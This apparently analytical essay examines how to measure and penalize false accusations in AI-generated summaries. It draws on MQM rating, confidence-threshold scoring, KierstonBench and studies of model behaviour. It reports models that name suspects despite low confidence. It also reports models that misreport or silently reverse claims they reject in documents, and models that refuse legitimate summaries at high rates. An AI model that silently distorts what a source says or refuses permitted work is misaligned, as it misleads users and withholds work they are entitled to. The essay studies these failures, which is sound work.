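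Raters find it harder to agree on finer severity scales. Many versions of MQM have a "critical" level above major, but Freitag and colleagues dropped it because they expected the distinction to be highly subjective. Even without it, the strictest of six raters gave Chinese-to-English translations error scores 26 percent above the average, and the most lenient gave scores 29 percent below it. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) puts the agreement between pairs of MQM raters at about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English. This agreement is only moderate, but it was higher than when raters gave each passage a single overall grade.

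Freitag and colleagues reduced the effect of differences between raters by having each rater judge all ten translations of the same document, so a strict rater was strict with every system. A benchmark for accusations could do the same. Its annotators could also judge only whether the summary links an identifiable person to a serious wrong, instead of grading how serious each accusation is. They would still disagree about sentences such as "Orme failed to report the loss", but the benchmark could report the score with and without the disputed cases.

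### Reporting accusations as a separate rate

Reporting fabricated accusations as a separate rate avoids the need to choose a weight. In the example, A makes one per 1,000 summaries and B makes five, and readers can decide how much that matters relative to the total number of errors.

An average score can hide this kind of difference. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital administration, describes a trial of software that drafts notes from consultations. In half of the 356 notes, clinicians changed no more than 9 percent of the text, which suggests the drafts were mostly good. But 5.3 percent of the notes, or about 19, contained an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if nobody had corrected it.

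The main difficulty is that accusations are rare. If both models had the same true rate, six accusations would still split five to one or more unevenly about 22 percent of the time by chance. A's true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 180 summaries, and B's could be as low as 1 in 600.

Asgari and colleagues' results show how small counts can mislead. They report that new instructions to the model cut major hallucinations by 75 percent, but this was a fall from four to one across 25 consultations. If the instructions had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur more than a third of the time. By contrast, when the model first had to extract a list of facts from the transcript, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25. An increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for errors that cluster in the same notes.

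A weighted sum has the same problem, and the weight makes it harder to see. With a weight of 10, B scores 75 and A scores 59. If B had made one fewer accusation and A one more, B would have scored 65 and A 69, reversing the ranking. The separate rate at least shows readers that the result depends on a few sentences. Anyone who publishes a weighted score should therefore also publish the number of accusations it includes.

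Kalai and colleagues raise a different concern, that developers may care more about the main leaderboards than about any separate test. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong, which rewards guessing. If developers train their models to do well on those benchmarks, one more test that rewards caution may have little influence. Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks instead.

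### Stating how sure the model must be

Their proposal is to tell the model how confident it must be before it answers. The instructions state a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so to get the highest score, a model should answer only when its confidence is greater than *t*.

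| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

Kalai and colleagues had single factual questions in mind, but a developer could apply the rule to each claim in a summary, with a higher threshold for accusations. A claim would count as correct if the source supported it. Suppose a model is 95 percent sure that the article reports a charge against Orme. At a threshold of 0.9, including the charge has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5, so the model should include it. At 0.99, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 99, or −4, so the model should leave it out. The threshold for the day of the council meeting could stay at 0.5.

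I think a developer should choose how confident a model must be before it makes an accusation, then calculate the weight from that threshold. If a correct claim earns 1 point and a false accusation loses *w* points, the model should make the accusation only when its confidence is above *w*/(1 + *w*). A weight of 6 corresponds to a threshold of about 86 percent, and a weight of 24 to 96 percent. Most people would find it hard to say how many wrong weekdays are as bad as one false accusation, but many have a view on whether 86 percent confidence is enough to tell a stranger that someone is a thief.

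Kalai and colleagues don't propose a special penalty for accusations. They write that an ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They accept that a stated threshold may be "somewhat arbitrary or even random", but argue that it is still fair because the model is given the rule in advance. They also acknowledge that their framework doesn't distinguish between large and small errors. A higher threshold for accusations would require a rough judgment of harm, but only for one broad category of claims.

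### Whether models respond to the penalty

The rule works only if models act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions from three tests, including very hard ones, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99 percent sure. The models almost never declined to answer, however high the penalty. Telling them to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

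The researchers then had a simple program, instead of the models, withhold any answer for which the model's stated confidence was below the threshold. On the hardest test, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score of all ten models in the main comparison. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, rose from −0.69 to almost zero. But most of the models were far too confident in their wrong answers, so none of the ten scored above zero, which is what a model would score by never answering.

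A model can also decline more often without adjusting to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested four families of small open models, each at three stages of training. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the share of questions they declined at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the share declined, but it fell by less than one percentage point. Without the line, some models made inconsistent decisions on up to 40 percent of questions, such as declining at a low threshold and then answering the same question at a higher one.

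Larger models seem to do better. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues later tested four frontier models. All four declined more questions as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than a model that never answers.

Both studies used questions with short answers, so they don't show how a model would treat an accusation in a summary. They do suggest that adding "false accusations cost 99 points" to the instructions may achieve little, and that any drop in accusations afterwards could simply be a reaction to the wording. A program outside the model could instead delete any accusation that a checker rates as less than 99 percent likely to be supported by the source, but the checker's probabilities would have to be accurate for accusations. Moon found that a threshold adjusted on one set of trivia questions worked less well on another, so a developer would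 have to adjust it on real accusations, and no published collection labels them.

### Naming suspects in KierstonBench

*Kierston & KierstonBench* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) presents the benchmark that comes closest to penalizing false accusations. KierstonBench tests language models as investigators, using a simulation of about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, and the phone, bank, court and license-plate records their daily lives would produce. Models search these records to answer questions such as who fired a gun on a street corner. Like summarization, the task requires a model to say only what its sources support, and the simulation shows who was really responsible.

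Scores run from −1 to 1, and declining to answer scores 0. A full name earns 0.3 points if it is right and loses 0.3 if it is wrong. Adding a date of birth raises the stakes to 0.6, and a Social Security number raises them to 1. When a model submits a ranked list of suspects, the program divides each amount by the suspect's place on the list:

score = best correct credit / its rank − sum of (wrong credit / its rank)

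The subtracted term can't exceed 1. If a model lists an innocent person first and the real culprit second, identifying both by Social Security number, it scores 1/2 − 1, or −0.5. A model therefore can't avoid a low score by naming everyone who was nearby.

Sixteen models attempted 32 tasks, five of which asked them to identify the person behind a shooting, an explosion or an abduction. No model correctly identified a culprit in any of the five. In 53 of the 80 attempts, the model identified the wrong person and received the lowest possible score. In 26 it declined, and in one it produced no answer. Some of the tasks may have been impossible to solve, since Semenov and Dorofeev deliberately kept cases with too little evidence. In those cases, the correct response was to name nobody.

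The researchers found that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 ranked suspects by gun ownership, criminal records and whether they left the area afterwards. In the school shooting, this led the models toward armed adults, but the shooter was a student who had died at the scene. Both models submitted names even when they had recorded low confidence in their notes. Wang and colleagues found the same gap between confidence and action.

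The penalty also changed which model came first. GPT-6 Sol had the highest average, 0.55, and Fable 5.1 came second with 0.52. Fable got full marks on 19 tasks and Sol on only 17, but Fable scored below zero on five tasks and Sol on none. Fable would have led by 0.65 to 0.55 if those negative scores had counted as zero, and it would still have led if they had counted for less than about 78 percent of their actual value. Semenov and Dorofeev ran each task only once per model and warn that a second attempt could change small differences, so neither model has a secure lead. Still, the two models' errors differ in the same way as those of A and B in the invented example.

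The penalty is mild by Kalai and colleagues' rule. A wrong identification loses as many points as a correct one gains, so a model should name a suspect whenever it is more than 50 percent sure. That threshold may be reasonable for a lead that a detective will check, but it is far too low for a summary that a neighbor or an employer may believe without checking. At a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong name would lose nine times as many points. If the models had given the same answers and their negative scores had been multiplied by nine, Fable's average would have fallen to about −0.49 and Sol's would have stayed at 0.55.

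The models' instructions encouraged them to decline when the evidence was insufficient but didn't include the scoring rules. The models might have answered differently if the instructions had stated the penalty. Kalai and colleagues would consider this omission unfair, since a model can't choose the best strategy for a rule it hasn't been given. The omission is realistic, though, because people who ask for a summary don't usually say how much harm a false accusation would do.

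A harsher penalty alone would also favor models that say very little. GPT-6 Luna declined 22 of the 32 tasks and scored below zero on just one, but it averaged only 0.15. Declining so often helped it avoid nearly all false identifications but made it of little use as an investigator. A summarizer could similarly avoid false accusations by leaving out true ones.

### A test before release

Suppose a developer uses a pass-or-fail test and releases a model only if it makes at most two false accusations in 1,000 summaries. If model A's true rate is 1 in 1,000 and model B's is 5 in 1,000, A will pass about 92 percent of the time and B about 12 percent. A limit of zero would stop B almost every time, but it would also reject A in nearly two-thirds of tests. The limit should therefore depend on the sample size, and the developer should fix both beforehand. Retesting weakens the limit, since B would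 have nearly an even chance of passing at least once if the developer tested it on five fresh samples.

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called "private person defamation". The team behind Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities and a national computing center, ran it before releasing version 1.5. The testers imagined a user who looks up a real person and gets partly wrong, damaging information. They checked whether the model would go along with a prompt that assumed a nonexistent lawsuit, and whether it would write a biography with enough correct details to identify a private person but false claims about that person's life.

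The team ran its tests in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. It chose Serbian because the language has less training text and a different alphabet. The results varied widely between languages and between names. In most cases the model refused to write about the person. When it did write, it added a disclaimer or gave too little detail for a reader to identify a real person. It almost always rejected the false lawsuit, except in Serbian.

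The team decided that these results shouldn't block the release, because the model did better than other commonly used open models. This standard is weak protection for people the model might accuse, because it depends on how bad other models are, and the model passed despite a known failure in one language. Xu, Turki and colleagues don't report the number of prompts, the failure rate or the pass threshold for this test, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to failing or compare the next version with this one. Still, few developers have described any such test before a release, and the team learned from this one where the model needed work.

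The refusals also make the result hard to apply to summaries. A model that refuses to write about an unknown person from memory makes no false accusation, but someone who supplies an article about Orme expects a summary. The team's models also seem to refuse too readily, based on its own figures. On the hard part of a test for needless refusals, the smaller of the two released models refused 81.5 percent of prompts and the larger refused 67.6 percent, although some of those prompts deserved a refusal.

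Another objection to any test of accusations is that laws differ between countries. Adultery, for example, is a crime in only some countries, and courts disagree about what counts as defamation. The Apertus team did only minimal testing on requests about nonviolent crimes, citing "jurisdictional differences". Its defamation test largely avoided this problem because it concerned facts, such as whether a lawsuit exists, that don't depend on a country's defamation law. A summarization test could do the same by checking whether the source reports the charge, conviction or act that the summary describes. Designers would still have to decide which acts count as serious wrongs, but they could publish the list, and a developer in another country could change it and recalculate the score from the same labels.

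The false-lawsuit prompt would also be easy to adapt. A tester could supply the article about the missing £40,000, ask for a summary of the criminal case against Paul Orme, and count how often the model invents one. The test should include articles that do report a criminal case, so that a model can't pass by refusing every request. It should have a separate limit for each language, because an average over five languages could hide a failure in one.

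## Whether special treatment would suppress true accusations

A model that never accuses anyone will pass any test that counts only false accusations. Suppose a court convicts Paul Orme of stealing £40,000 from a fund and the local newspaper reports it. A model trained to avoid accusations might write that the council "discussed problems with a fund". That summary contains nothing false, but a villager deciding whether to vote for Orme wouldn't learn about the conviction, and the people who relied on the fund would see the theft described only as a problem.

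Developers have a reason to tolerate such omissions. Orme can sue over a false accusation, but a voter who never hears about a true one has nobody to sue and probably doesn't know anything is missing. Asgari and colleagues also found in their clinical study that models already leave out a great deal.

### Accusation precision and recall

Two rates together can show whether a model avoids false accusations by dropping true ones:

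accusation precision = accusations in the summaries that the source supports / all accusations in the summaries

accusation recall = accusations in the source that the summaries keep / all accusations in the source

Suppose one model, which includes accusations freely, summarizes a set of articles containing 100 accusations. It reports 80 accurately, drops 5 and overstates 15, for example by turning "Reyes accused Orme of taking the money" into "Orme took the money". It also invents 5, so its summaries contain 100 accusations, 80 of which the articles support.

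| Model | Accusations written | Supported | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses freely | 100 | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Reports only the 10 clearest accusations | 10 | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| Never accuses anyone | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0% |

A model that never reports an accusation has undefined precision, because the calculation is 0 divided by 0. A benchmark that treated this as a perfect score would rank that model above any model that made even one false accusation, however useful its summaries were. The silent model's recall would be zero, so a developer who publishes a false-accusation rate should also publish recall.

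A short summary has to leave things out, so even a good model will omit some accusations. A fairer test than recall alone is to compare accusations with equally prominent facts from the same articles. If a model keeps 70 percent of those facts but only 40 percent of the accusations, it is probably avoiding accusations rather than just saving space.

Measuring recall also takes far fewer summaries than measuring the rate of fabricated accusations, because almost every crime report contains an accusation that a summary could drop. With 400 accusations from separate articles, a researcher could measure a recall of 80 percent to within about 4 percentage points.

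### How models summarize claims they reject

Nobody appears to have measured how often AI news summaries keep the accusations in their sources. The closest evidence concerns other claims that a model might be reluctant to repeat. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Zahraei, Singh and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words per document. The documents in a pair differ only in their central claim, which each presents as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. In one pair, the claims are that infants should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden death, and that they should sleep on their stomachs. The researchers chose each pair of claims so that models would accept one and reject the other.

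Twenty-two model versions from eight families summarized each document in one sentence. Another model then judged whether each summary kept the claim at full strength. A summary could still count as faithful if it added a clearly separate note that the claim might be wrong. On a sample of 100 summaries, the judge always agreed with the majority of five human annotators about which were faithful.

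The main measure was

gap = faithful summaries of accepted claims (%) − faithful summaries of rejected claims (%)

With a plain request for a summary, all 22 versions had a gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, faithfully summarizing 99.0 percent of the documents with accepted claims and 66.7 percent of those with rejected claims. GPT-4o's figures were 99.1 and 78.6 percent. Both models scored too high on accepted claims for a general inability to summarize to explain the gap.

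More capable models often did worse. The gap was 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 26.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. Telling the larger version to reason step by step before summarizing widened its gap to 40.7 points.

#### Growth during preference training

Two of the families, Tulu-3 and OLMo-3, are open models whose developers publish versions from several stages of training. In the earliest stage shown here, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The final stage rewards answers that pass a program's check, such as correct solutions to math problems.

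| Model | Gap after example answers | Gap after preference training | Gap in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during preference training in all four models, and the final stage did little to close it. Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the training pairs often mark a faithful summary of a harmful claim as the rejected answer, which trains the model to misreport the document rather than repeat the claim.

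They tested part of this explanation by training their own models with and without safety-related examples. Removing those examples reduced the gap after preference training from 40.4 to 32.9 points on documents about health, science and social bias, but increased it from 20.8 to 25.0 points on documents about mathematics and plain facts. Safety training therefore contributed to the problem on the first group of documents, but most of the gap remained without it, so a developer couldn't fix the problem just by dropping those examples.

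#### Silent reversals

Preference training also changed how summaries went wrong. A model that rejects a claim can refuse to summarize the document, add a correction, weaken "confirmed" to "claims", or report the opposite of what the document says without warning. On the 386 documents about health, science and social bias, Tulu-3 70B silently reversed 6.2 percent of the rejected claims before preference training and 46.9 percent after it. The share it weakened rose only from 2.3 to 4.9 percent.

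In an accusation, a silent reversal could turn "the court convicted Orme" into "the court cleared Orme". This does more damage than a refusal, because someone who gets a refusal knows to open the document. Claude Sonnet 4.6 silently reversed 1.3 percent of the rejected claims in the same group of documents, but refused to summarize 46.6 percent of them.

Such reversals may be rarer outside the experiment. The researchers also had seven models summarize 328 real Reddit posts with health misinformation. Given a plain request, each model wrote unfaithful summaries 37 to 46 percent of the time, but only 2 of all 4,592 responses, including those with step-by-step reasoning, were silent reversals. The models mostly weakened the claims instead. The posts made their claims less forcefully than the invented documents did. Court reports are usually formal and definite, so errors in summarizing them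 might be more like the errors made with the invented documents.

#### Applying the result to accusations

None of this directly measures how models report accusations against individuals. The documents cover health, science, social bias, mathematics, history and politics, and the researchers removed pairs that contained real named people. Applying the results to a report about Orme is an inference, and the study contains evidence for and against it.

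The best reason for doubt is that the gap nearly disappeared when the models had no firm belief. On 306 pairs about contested questions, such as whether neuroscience can fully explain consciousness, the average gap was −0.4 points. A model has no firm belief about whether a court convicted a local fund manager last week, so it may report what the article says. The risk of suppressing a true accusation seems greater for a famous person with a good reputation, especially if the conviction came after the model's training ended.

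A penalty for accusations, on the other hand, would teach the model to avoid a kind of sentence, whatever it believes about Orme. The closest comparison in the study is the social-bias documents, some of which call members of a religious or ethnic group criminal or dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized only 25.2 percent of the rejected claims in these documents, and GPT-4o 58.9 percent. Developers have good reasons to train models not to make such generalizations, but the models applied that training even when asked to report what someone else had written. A model penalized for accusing people could make the same mistake when summarizing a court report.

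The judge's rules also make the gap look larger than it would be for accusations. If a document stated a claim as confirmed, the judge counted a summary that began "according to the document" as weakening it. Many editors would want those words in a summary of an accusation. Counting weakened claims as faithful would still leave GPT-4o with a gap of about 15 points, down from 20.5.

### Names that ChatGPT would not write

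In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write certain names. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists six: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, David Mayer and Guido Scorza. 404 Media found that any prompt containing Mayer's, Zittrain's or Turley's name produced an error message and ended the chat. According to a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the cause was a fixed filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user.

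At least two of the names belong to people whom ChatGPT had falsely accused. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower in the case. TechSpot reports that OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the false statements and put a block on his name. ChatGPT had also linked Turley, a law professor, to a sexual harassment scandal that never happened, citing a *Washington Post* article. Techdirt interprets the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance legal threats.

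The filter stopped ChatGPT from repeating the accusation against Hood, but it also blocked every true statement that used his name. Anyone who asked for a summary of a news report about the bribery case would presumably have got an error when the summary named Hood, the whistleblower. The filter is much cruder than the one Volokh proposed, which would block particular false claims.

A block on a name also affects everyone who shares it. It wasn't clear which David Mayer OpenAI's filter was meant for, and a report of a real crime by any David Mayer would have triggered it. Willison (2024) noted that the filter applied only to the consumer ChatGPT apps and not to the service that other companies use to build on OpenAI's models, so those companies' products could still have repeated the false claims.

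By the time TechSpot reported on the filter, ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again but still stopped at the other five names. It isn't clear whether OpenAI has since removed those blocks.

### AI search after the 2026 rulings

After a Munich court held Google liable for an AI Overview in June 2026, some commentators expected search engines to say less. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicted that answer engines would grow cautious and stop naming businesses they could easily confuse with others. This is plausible, but it is a forecast, not a measurement. Connor reported that Google's public response emphasized the company's investment in the quality of Overviews.

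There is good evidence that Google was already withholding some Overviews about people. A study of more than 17,000 search results in Australia between April and June 2025 found the notice "An AI Overview is not available for this search" most often on searches about political figures and sensitive political topics. ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) points out that the notice doesn't tell users whether Google lacked reliable information, had a technical problem or chose not to answer.

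Google may also treat similar questions about different people differently. Lubin reported in *The Independent* in 2025 that a search about whether Donald Trump was in cognitive decline returned the notice, while the same search about Joe Biden returned a summary. Kennedy (2025), in *Google appears to be throttling AI searches*, tried a similar search about Trump and got only links. Kennedy suggested that Google might fear making an error on a sensitive subject or might fear the president's reaction. We can't tell from these searches which explanation is right. The example shows how providing a summary about one politician and not another could mislead voters, although a question about someone's health isn't an accusation of a crime.

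These findings all predate the Munich ruling, as does the low rate of Overviews on political searches that Xu and colleagues measured in March and April 2026. The only later measurement seems to be an audit of 4,480 election-related searches by AlgorithmWatch, a German advocacy group. According to Renascence's *Google AI Overviews on Elections Found Inconsistent, Narrow* (2026), the group found that Overviews appear inconsistently. Without a comparable count from before June, this inconsistency is not evidence that Google has changed its practice in response to the courts.

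A researcher could look for such a change by running the same searches every week in Germany and Austria, covering people and companies with and without real convictions, and recording whether an Overview appeared and whether it mentioned any conviction. If a German court ruled against Google again and Overviews about convicted people then became rarer in Germany but not in Austria, the ruling would be the likely cause. There is currently no good evidence on whether AI search has begun to withhold true accusations because of the 2026 rulings.

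### Keeping the accuser in the summary

A developer doesn't always have to choose between precision and recall. The model that accuses freely overstated 15 accusations by leaving out who had made them. Deleting those 15 sentences leaves 85 accusations in the summaries, 80 of them supported. Restoring the missing attributions instead keeps all 100 accusations, 95 of them supported.

| Change to the 15 overstated accusations | Precision | Recall |
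|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Delete them | 94% | 80% |
| Restore the accuser and the word "alleged" where the source has them | 95% | 95% |

Both changes make the summaries far safer for the people named in them, but only restoring the attributions keeps the accusations that the newspaper reported. The model still has to remove the five invented accusations, because attribution can't fix them.

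The wording has to match what the source reports. "Alleged" protects Orme while he awaits trial, but it misleads readers if a court has already convicted him.

| What the article reports | Faithful | Overstated | Softened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes says Orme took the money, and he denies it | "Reyes accused Orme of taking £40,000, which he denies." | "Orme took £40,000." | "Orme faces questions over the fund." |
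| Police have charged Orme with theft | "Police have charged Orme with theft." | "Orme stole £40,000." | "Police are looking into the fund." |
| A court has convicted Orme of theft | "A court convicted Orme of theft." | "Orme has several convictions for theft." | "Orme allegedly stole £40,000." |

A developer who told a model to add "allegedly" to every accusation would get the last row wrong. Broad instructions can backfire in other ways. Zahraei and colleagues told models to report only what the document stated and add no judgment of their own. GPT-4o's rate of faithfully summarizing rejected claims rose from 78.6 to 96.1 percent, but the rate for Google's Gemma 3 12B fell from 86.7 to 80.1 percent. Gemma had often repeated the claim accurately and added a separate warning, which the new instruction forbade.

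Including the accused person's denial matters as much as naming the accuser. Business Law Today's *Beyond the Search Bar* (2024) describes an AI Overview that said the chess grandmaster Hans Niemann had admitted cheating against Magnus Carlsen. Niemann had denied it and had filed a $100 million lawsuit against his accusers. The Overview probably paraphrased his comments about online games he played when he was much younger. A summary could have reported both the accusation and the denial in one sentence, without avoiding the subject.

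Attribution takes up some of the limited space in a phone notification, but "Auditor accuses fund manager of taking £40,000" still fits on a lock screen. This summary leaves Orme under suspicion, but the suspicion comes from what Reyes said and the newspaper printed. A reader who knows who made the accusation can judge how much to believe it.

Developers could also teach this through preference training, the stage at which the gap grew most. Zahraei and colleagues repeated that stage for Tulu-3 8B with pairs in which the preferred answer was a faithful summary of a rejected claim. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points, but they didn't check whether the model became less safe in other ways. For accusations, each pair in which the worse answer invents a charge would need a matching pair in which the worse answer leaves out one that the document contains.

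A researcher could test for suppression by writing pairs of court reports that differ only in whether the jury convicted or acquitted the defendant, then comparing how often a model reports each verdict correctly. If the model correctly reported 98 percent of acquittals but only 80 percent of convictions, the penalty for false accusations would be suppressing true ones.
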